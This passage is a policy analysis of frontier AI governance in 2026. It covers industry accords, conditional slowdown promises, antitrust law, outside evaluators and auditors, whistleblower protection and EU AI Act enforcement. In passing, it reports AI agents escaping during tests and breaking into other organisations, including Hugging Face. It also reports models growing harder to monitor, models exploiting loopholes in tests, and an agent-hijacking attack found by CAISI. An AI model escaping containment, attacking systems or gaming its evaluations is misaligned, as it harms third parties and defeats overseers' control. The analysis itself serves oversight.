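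On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Companies that disagree about how fast AI should be developed signed it, probably because it does not require anyone to slow down. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

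On 30 November, OpenAI further proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. For the first threshold, they would have to show that they could still monitor the model reliably. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

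The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ* to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

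Unlike training compute, perplexity would reflect a more efficient training method. But InfoCom reports that Pachocki himself considers it hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also does not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI published its own models' results, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

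### Why a company might promise to pause only if others do

A promise that depends on rivals can look like an excuse, but it can be rational even for a company that sincerely wants to slow down. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or continue, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for the first company:

| | Rival slows down | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 8 | 2 |
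| Company continues | 7 | 4 |

The company would most like both to slow down. If its rival continues, however, slowing down alone gives it the worst result. Let *q* be the chance that the rival slows down. The company does better by slowing down if

8*q* + 2(1 − *q*) > 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* has to be greater than two-thirds. A company that is only 60 percent sure of its rival will continue, even though both would prefer to slow down. If it can instead promise to slow down once it sees its rival do so, it gets 8 or 4 and avoids the 2.

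OpenAI said in November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It has also called for international standards to solve such collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

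An agreement to slow down is harder to reach when more rivals must join. If a slowdown is worthwhile only when all five rivals join, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of joining, the chance that all five join is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. A single reluctant company, such as Meta, can therefore be enough to keep the others from slowing down.

The companies may also be more tempted to cheat than in the table. If continuing alone were worth 9 instead of 7, each company would do better by continuing, no matter what its rival did. An agreement could still last if the companies could watch each other. A company that cheated would gain 1 point in each period until its rival noticed and resumed work, after which it would get 4 instead of 8. The longer the cheating stayed hidden, the more the company would gain. Joint promises therefore depend on evidence that outside evaluators or hardware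 checks might supply.

When AI companies promise to slow down only if their competitors do, they can all keep that promise without slowing down, because each can wait for another to go first. To prevent this, one company has to act first, as Anthropic did with outside evaluators, or all of them have to start on an agreed date.

### Antitrust limits

Rival AI companies could break the law by agreeing on when to release models. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering their possible benefits, and a court could well treat an agreement to release no new models for six months as a limit on output. Companies that violate the Act face fines of up to $100 million, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

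A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price because it feared that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that an association cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Anthropic's argument about competitive pressure resembles the one the Court rejected.

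Even offering a conditional promise carries some legal risk. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had said on a public call with analysts on what terms the company would end a price war with its only rival. A chief executive who announces that his company will delay its next model if a named competitor does the same makes a comparable offer, though about safety rather than price.

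Antitrust law allows a company to slow down by its own decision, even after seeing a rival do so, as long as they have not agreed on it. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law that slows them all, and they may write safety standards together if the standards do not serve mainly to shut out competitors or restrict sales. Altman was therefore probably right when he said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption to begin work on measures such as safety cases and independent audits. A coordinated limit on the pace of development is much more likely to need an exemption, or a statute that imposes the limit directly. On 30 November, Amodei presented legislative proposals on the pace of development, a few hours before OpenAI published its own plan.

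Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If the body published a test for monitoring that any developer could take, courts would probably treat the test like other industry standards. An additional agreement among its members on when each could train its next model would be much closer to what the Sherman Act prohibits.

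## Outside evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers

Even if rival companies agreed on a common safety test, outsiders would need to know whether each company ran it properly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that companies' own reports cannot replace outside checks, and lists audits and whistleblower protection among the ways to verify a developer's claims. An evaluator tests a model, for example by trying to get past its safeguards. An auditor checks whether a company has met a duty, such as following its own safety framework. A whistleblower, usually an employee, reports a danger or breach that evaluators and auditors may have missed.

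### What evaluators get to see

What an evaluator can learn depends mostly on what the developer hands over.

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public version of the model | Whether ordinary users can get harmful help | Whether a refusal conceals a dangerous ability |
| Model without its safeguards | What someone could do with stolen weights or a successful jailbreak | Whether the model saw the test questions during training |
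| Internal records | How the company trained the model and whether staff acted on warnings | Anything the company did not record or chose to withhold |

An evaluator who tried jailbreaks on the public version of GPT-6 Astra would have seen mostly refusals and learned little about what the model could do without its safeguards.

Two government bodies have had deeper access: the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described giving the British institute versions of its models with some safeguards removed, along with unpublished details of how the safeguards worked. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security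 flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Neither body was set up with the power to demand access to a model, and both rely on voluntary agreements with companies. The European Commission is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets it require access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Illinois will require large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer could comply by disclosing that none did.

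METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, also depends on companies' consent. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR also used internal records in its later investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

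Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) found that the public rarely sees the terms of such contracts, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. They also point out that the British and American testers found problems that developers fixed before release. Access that depends on the developer's consent therefore does some good, at least while the developer wants to hear about problems. An evaluator who published a damaging result against a company's wishes might not get to test its next model.

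### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Most outside tests happen shortly before a release. An evaluator embedded in the company could follow a model through training and internal deployment, when it can already do harm.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, but it is unclear whether any had started work on those terms by early December. The value of embedding evaluators will depend on the details. If a company chooses its evaluators, limits which records they read and approves what they publish, it keeps most of the control it has now. Evaluators would be in a much stronger position if they could tell a regulator about a serious danger without asking the company first.

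### Audits required by law

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets the definition, whichever is later.

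The auditor checks whether the company published a safety framework on the required subjects, followed it, and described its risks truthfully. In the report, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. But the Act does not ask the auditor to test a model or to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a company that follows a lax framework could pass.

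The auditor may see everything "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict copying or note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that version too. The officials who enforce the Act could therefore know less about a breach than the auditor.

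A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Officials would notice immediately because the company would have no report to publish, so the chance of detection *p* is close to 1. If an audit cost $2 million, a company would still save at least $1 million by skipping its first one, before counting any damage to its reputation. That damage would probably matter more than the fine.

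California and New York do not require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But on 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws that prepare for an auditing profession. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess AI risks. Officials have until the start of 2028 to write the criteria, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

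| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer, from those the state designates | The developer, from those on the register |
| Who pays? | The developer, but the fee cannot depend on the result | The developer may pay market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result | The developer may pay reasonable fees |
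| What may the auditor see? | Everything reasonably necessary | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the developer agrees to, but the report must list gaps in access |
| Who reads the report? | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | The developer; the state gets a yearly report on the auditor's methods | The developer |

The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the bill's framework as voluntary. Developers may still use it because, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court must treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive.

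AB 1405 has the more detailed rules on independence. Auditors may not review systems they helped to build, or look for a job with a client during the audit. Someone who worked for the developer on the matter under audit has to wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also prohibited auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but lawmakers dropped that rule, so an auditor who hopes to be hired by the developer afterward still has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods both for developers' staff who become auditors and for auditors who join developers.

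### How much assurance an audit gives

An auditor who reads a company's summary of its tests can be less certain than one who reruns them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers of a report this difference. At level 1, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors mainly assess one system and rely heavily on information the company provides. At level 2, they see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine the whole company, including its internal use of models.

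At each higher level, auditors would check more of the company's claims for themselves, and at level 4 they could rule out significant deception. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Some of these researchers work for organisations that already assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from greater demand for audits. However, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits are expensive and that higher levels cost more.

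The Illinois audit could come close to level 2, since it covers the company's internal controls and gives the auditor access to confidential records. But a timid auditor could read "reasonably necessary" narrowly and stay near level 1. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, but the Act does not require it to use any such scale.

A yearly audit also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models only a few months old, so a report could appear after most customers had moved to a newer model. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. They also propose automatic monitoring, and extra reviews after major releases or incidents.

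### The Gujarat trial

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, spent two years testing a different system with 473 plants. For 233 of them, picked at random, they changed several rules:

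- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers revisited some plants to repeat the measurements, a procedure known as a back-check. They repeated about a fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept the old system. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of them exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from their chimneys, but back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

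Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest people. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make the median plant cleaner than about 58 percent of plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed.

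A simple calculation shows why the old system encouraged lying. Suppose an AI auditor earns $4 million a year from a developer, and a lenient report raises the chance of being hired again from 50 to 90 percent. Leniency is then worth

0.4 × $4 million = $1.6 million

in expected fees for the next year. If there is a 5 percent chance that someone exposes the false report, the auditor comes out ahead by lying unless exposure would cost more than $32 million. Random assignment removes the $1.6 million, because the report no longer affects who gets the next contract.

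Back-checks make exposure more likely. If engineers repeat each reading with a probability of one in five, an auditor who falsifies ten readings escapes any check with a probability of only

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 percent.

### What the AI laws leave out

The Illinois and California laws adopt none of the four changes. Developers still choose their auditors and pay them directly, nobody routinely repeats a sample of the auditors' work, and auditors earn no bonus for accuracy. SB 315 and SB 813 prohibit fees that depend on the result, but an auditor on a fixed fee can still be lenient to be hired again.

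California's register offers some control over auditors, since anyone can report misconduct and officials can investigate and remove an auditor. But if nobody notices a false report, nobody will complain about it, though a random back-check could still find it. Brundage and colleagues propose an approach closer to back-checks, in which a body would oversee AI auditors as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the firms that audit American public companies. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

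Copying the Gujarat system would be harder in AI, mainly because pollution has an agreed measure and the adequacy of a safeguard does not. Two engineers can sample the same chimney and compare the results with a legal limit in milligrams per cubic metre. Honest auditors might disagree about the same evidence on a safeguard, so a second auditor's different finding would not show that the first had lied.

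Some parts of an AI audit can be repeated, much like a reading of a chimney's emissions. A second auditor could check whether the company ran a promised test before release, whether two employees approved each copy of the weights, or how quickly staff answered a sample of alerts. Repeating these checks would discourage false reports about whether a company followed its framework, which is most of what Illinois asks auditors to establish, but it would not show how good the framework was.

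The market is also much smaller. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but only a few companies develop frontier models, and few people are qualified to audit them. Losing one client would hurt an AI auditor badly, which makes independence more important. But random assignment does little to protect independence if only two or three firms can do the work, and a developer would object to showing its secrets to an auditor it had no say in choosing. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted that the 2028 start date gives the field only about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

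### Whistleblowers

Employees can know things that no test or document would reveal. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring at the company. An evaluator who examined one of its finished models would not have learned of this problem, and an auditor might have missed it without talking to the right people.

Protection matters even if few employees are willing to speak up. Suppose 20 people know about a danger and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

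1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

If better protection raised each person's chance of reporting to 10 percent, the chance that at least one of them would report would rise to 88 percent. If only three people knew, it would rise from 14 to 27 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real employees influence each other, but secrecy inside a company clearly reduces the value of whistleblower laws. It also makes anonymity harder, because a report from a team of three leaves few suspects.

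The Illinois Act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. They may report that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

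These employees can go to the state's emergency management agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The Act does not list journalists or the public. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the whistleblower monthly updates, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company does not have to share it with that person.

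California's law protects the same kind of employee in nearly the same terms. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that employees in California can sue a company that retaliates, ask for a court order and recover their legal fees. The Illinois Act prohibits retaliation but sets no fine for it, and employees cannot sue under the Act itself. An employee fired in retaliation would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's frontier law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, though the state's general labour law offers some protection.

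Auditors' staff have narrower protection. AB 1405 covers reports that their own firm broke the auditing rules, but not reports about dangers they discover at a developer.

### Lawful but dangerous conduct

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 13 current and former employees of AI companies argued that ordinary whistleblower protections do too little because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. Contracts can also keep employees from speaking out. In 2024, OpenAI dropped exit agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company.

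The state AI laws close part of this gap by protecting certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. But a release that an engineer believes could lead to 20 deaths would fall below the laws' threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Engineers may also be unprotected if their job is to make the model more useful and someone else handles safety incidents. General laws in Illinois and New York protect employees more broadly when they report a substantial and specific danger to the public. California's general law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, so the gap is wider in the state where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters.

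A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to reach a set number of deaths or result from illegal conduct. Employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and an employment contract could not take those rights away.

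The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

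## The EU Code of Practice and technical standards

Auditors need detailed criteria to judge whether a company tested its model properly, and statutes rarely provide them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, but leaves most of the methods to other documents. The main one is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025.

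### How a technical text becomes binding

A technical standard describes in detail how to make, test or manage something. Companies can ignore a standard unless something else gives it force, which can happen in several ways:

- A law can require companies to follow it. Many US states do this with the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes, so an electrician who breaks the code also breaks the law.
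- A law can offer a presumption of compliance. If a toy maker follows the official European standard, authorities presume that the toy meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A maker who ignores the standard has to prove compliance another way.
- A customer can write it into a contract. A bank could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the developer follows a security standard, and sue if the developer later stops. This works even in a country without an AI law.
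- A court can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

The Code of Practice works most like the AI Act's presumption of conformity, although only a formal European standard gives developers the full presumption. Signing is voluntary, and developers who sign and follow the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). They must still obey the Act itself.

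### The AI Act's duties and the Code's steps

All developers of general-purpose models have to document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer has further duties, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including through organised attempts to find its weaknesses and ways to misuse it;
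- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the buildings and machines it runs on from cyberattacks.

The Code's safety and security chapter turns these duties into a procedure, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises. A developer first writes a safety framework, at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It gives a complete copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Suppose the developer is preparing a model that writes software. It then takes these steps:

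1. **Identify risks.** The developer lists what could go wrong, including risks that the Code names, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It writes scenarios, for example one in which a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers.
2. **Analyse them.** It tests whether the model can do what the scenario requires, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a description.
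3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** It compares the results with risk levels that it defined beforehand in measurable terms, and leaves a safety margin for mistakes.
4. **Mitigate them.** If a risk is too high, the developer adds measures such as filters, refusal training or a gradual release, and then assesses the model again.
5. **Report.** It sends the AI Office a report on the model before release. Later it reports serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure.

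The safety margin can change the decision in the third step. For example, a developer might consider the risk unacceptable if the model completes 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 42 percent, but the developer thinks better prompts might add another 10 points. This margin raises the estimate to 52 percent, so the developer has to add safeguards before going ahead.

After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith, and normally must let them publish within 30 business days. These terms put evaluators in a stronger position than METR had in 2025, when OpenAI's staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.

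### Signatories and refusers

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and complained in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

A company that does not sign the Code may use other methods to meet the Act's duties, but it has to show that they are adequate. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the differences. For example, if Meta gave outside evaluators no access to a model with systemic risk, it would have to explain what it did instead to find the same problems. The Commission also warns that companies outside the Code may receive more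 requests for information.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, require a developer to correct a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Rules for using these powers took effect on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that they cover how a developer must provide access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts and how a developer can respond to preliminary findings.

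The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3 percent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Under the deterrence condition, it would adopt a €30 million safety measure if the chance of paying that fine were above 5 percent. But if the measure also delayed a model and cost another €300 million, the chance would have to exceed 55 percent.

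Losing access to the European market could cost more. If the same company earned a fifth of its revenue from EU sales of one model, an eight-week ban would cost it about €615 million in sales.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that roughly ten companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety and roughly 20 companies were asked about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"* reported that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission attached guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined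 for that alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic received particular attention because their agents had broken into other organisations during tests. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it considered them insufficient. On 6 November, the Commission sent the companies more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

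Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents, as the Act requires. But the Commission learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The reporting duty therefore depends on developers' own monitoring, because they cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

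In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information. So four months after its enforcement powers began, it had announced no fine or restriction against either company. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years".

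The Commission also has to consider how the United States might respond. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". If such threats make the Commission more reluctant to fine American developers, they lower *p* even when there is good evidence of a breach.

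### Whether the Act covers testing

The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents, because the agents were being tested when they escaped. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during a test, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

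The official's interpretation would let the AI Office act after a harmful escape, but would not clearly let it act against a developer whose weak containment had not yet failed. Bloomberg's sources suggested a different argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission could show this, it might be able to require better precautions before an escape.

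The exemption may prevent the Commission from enforcing some of what signatories have promised. Under the Code, signatories should continue developing a model only if they consider its risks acceptable. A company could break that promise months before release and then argue in court that the Act did not yet apply.

### The AI Office's staff and its task

Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. They have to read frameworks and model reports, follow up on incidents and check companies' claims.

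Suppose that checking one model thoroughly takes five people two months, or ten person-months. If ten developers each released four models a year, this would take

10 × 4 × 10 = 400 person-months,

or about 33 full-time staff. Only seven people would remain for everything else. The Office can get help from its scientific panel of 60 experts and can appoint outside evaluators, but it still needs staff who can judge their work. A report by the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes.

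Without enough staff, the AI Office has to trust much of what developers report. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and others warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to independently verify claims about compute use and test results.

Mätzler reports that the Office has created other sources of information, including a channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain if the model's developer breaks the Act. These companies may notice problems early, although one that depends on a single model might hesitate to accuse its supplier.

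### Formal standards

Standards bodies are writing more formal texts, mostly for AI in general.

| Text | Who writes it | What can give it force |
|---|---|---|
| European standards for the AI Act | A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | A presumption of compliance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | Contracts that require a certificate |
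| AI Risk Management Framework | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Contracts, or laws that refer to it |
| Technical reports of the Frontier Model Forum | An industry group of large AI developers | Regulators or courts that treat them as good practice |

The European committee is working mainly on standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the committee missed that deadline. Companies would have had to meet the high-risk duties from August 2026 without standards to explain them. The Commission therefore proposed a delay in November 2025 that depended on when the standards were ready.

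Lawmakers agreed to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Lawmakers did not need to postpone the duties for general-purpose models, partly because the Code already gave developers a way to show compliance.

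ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI. It requires a company to assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier checks that the system exists and works as described. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. A certificate helps a buyer who cannot inspect a developer, but it does not mean that any particular model passed a safety test.

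NIST's framework, also from 2023, is voluntary. It organises risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST states that the framework does not prescribe how much risk a company should tolerate.

The Frontier Model Forum's reports deal more directly with the problems of frontier developers, covering subjects such as dangerous-capability tests and safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the group in 2023. Its members know which methods are practical, but they have an incentive to recommend those they already use.

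Industry influence is a problem for formal standards too. Standards committees need people who understand the technology, and many of these people work for the companies that will have to follow the standards. A large company can pay an employee to attend meetings for years, which a small charity can seldom afford. The EU put independent experts in charge of drafting the Code and let companies, researchers and civil society comment. This gave companies less control over the text, but they still supplied much of the information about what was feasible.

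### A procedure does not fix a level of safety

Most of these texts tell a developer to measure a risk, decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if necessary. Two developers can follow this procedure and end up with very different levels of safety.

Under a requirement to have adequate safeguards against misuse, developer A might decide that its model may answer at most one in 1,000 harmful requests, while developer B allows up to one in 20. Each tests its model, adds filters until it meets its own limit, and writes a report explaining why it chose that limit. If each model receives a million harmful requests, A's answers up to 1,000 and B's up to 50,000. An auditor who checked only whether the developers had followed their own procedures would pass both.

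The AI Office can also challenge B's limit, because the Code requires developers to justify what they consider acceptable. However, the Office would need a reason to reject one in 20, and the Code does not set a numerical limit. It could ask B to explain why its model should be allowed to answer 50 times as many harmful requests as A's. B might reply that its model is less capable, so each answer does less harm.

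Even the Code's procedures can be unclear. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the Code's requirements about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report distinguishes responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the system works. Its detailed checklist for companies makes these duties easier to audit, but a company could assign every role correctly and still choose a weak limit on misuse.

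Standards could instead set a numerical limit, as Gujarat's pollution rules do for dust from chimneys. A standard might require that no more than one in 1,000 harmful requests succeed in an agreed test. But a developer could train its model on that test and leave it vulnerable to other attacks. The same limit may also be far too lax for requests for help with a biological weapon and stricter than necessary for requests for help with a minor fraud.

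Measurement is not yet good enough to solve these problems. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often exploit loopholes in the tests. In a foreword to the same report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described risk management frameworks as "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". A number in a standard could therefore look precise without measuring how safe the model is in use.

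### "State of the art" clauses

Lawmakers can make a requirement more flexible by referring to the "state of the art". Under the Code, developers must have a state-of-the-art safety framework and estimate risks with state-of-the-art methods. If researchers publish a much better way to test for jailbreaks, developers may have to adopt it without any change to the Code. This partly answers the objections that standards take too long to write and that today's measurements are poor.

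German law has dealt with such clauses for decades. In its Kalkar decision of 1978, about a nuclear reactor, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three levels of requirement:

| Requirement | What a company has to do | How it might apply to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practitioners already do | Use the filters that most developers use |
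| State of the art | What the most advanced technology allows, even if few companies use it | Use the best filter that works in practice |
| State of science and technology | Whatever the latest science considers necessary | Withhold the model if no filter is good enough |

Under the strictest standard, a company cannot excuse a danger on the grounds that nobody knows how to prevent it. The court held that the authorities must refuse a reactor licence if the necessary precautions are not yet technically possible. A state-of-the-art requirement alone is weaker, because the best available safeguard may still be inadequate. The Code also lets a developer proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the developer itself decides at first what counts as acceptable.

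The state of the art is also hard to determine. In SaferAI's scoring of safety frameworks, a typical company could have roughly tripled its score by copying the best practice on every criterion. A regulator who took typical practice as the standard would demand far less than one who combined the best practices.

Developers keep some of their best methods secret, for good reasons as well as bad ones. An attacker could use a detailed description of a filter to get around it. A developer that invents a better safeguard could also raise the standard that regulators expect of it, which gives it a small reason to keep the safeguard secret. But a competitor cannot adopt a safeguard it has never heard of, and a court might hesitate to punish it for lacking one.

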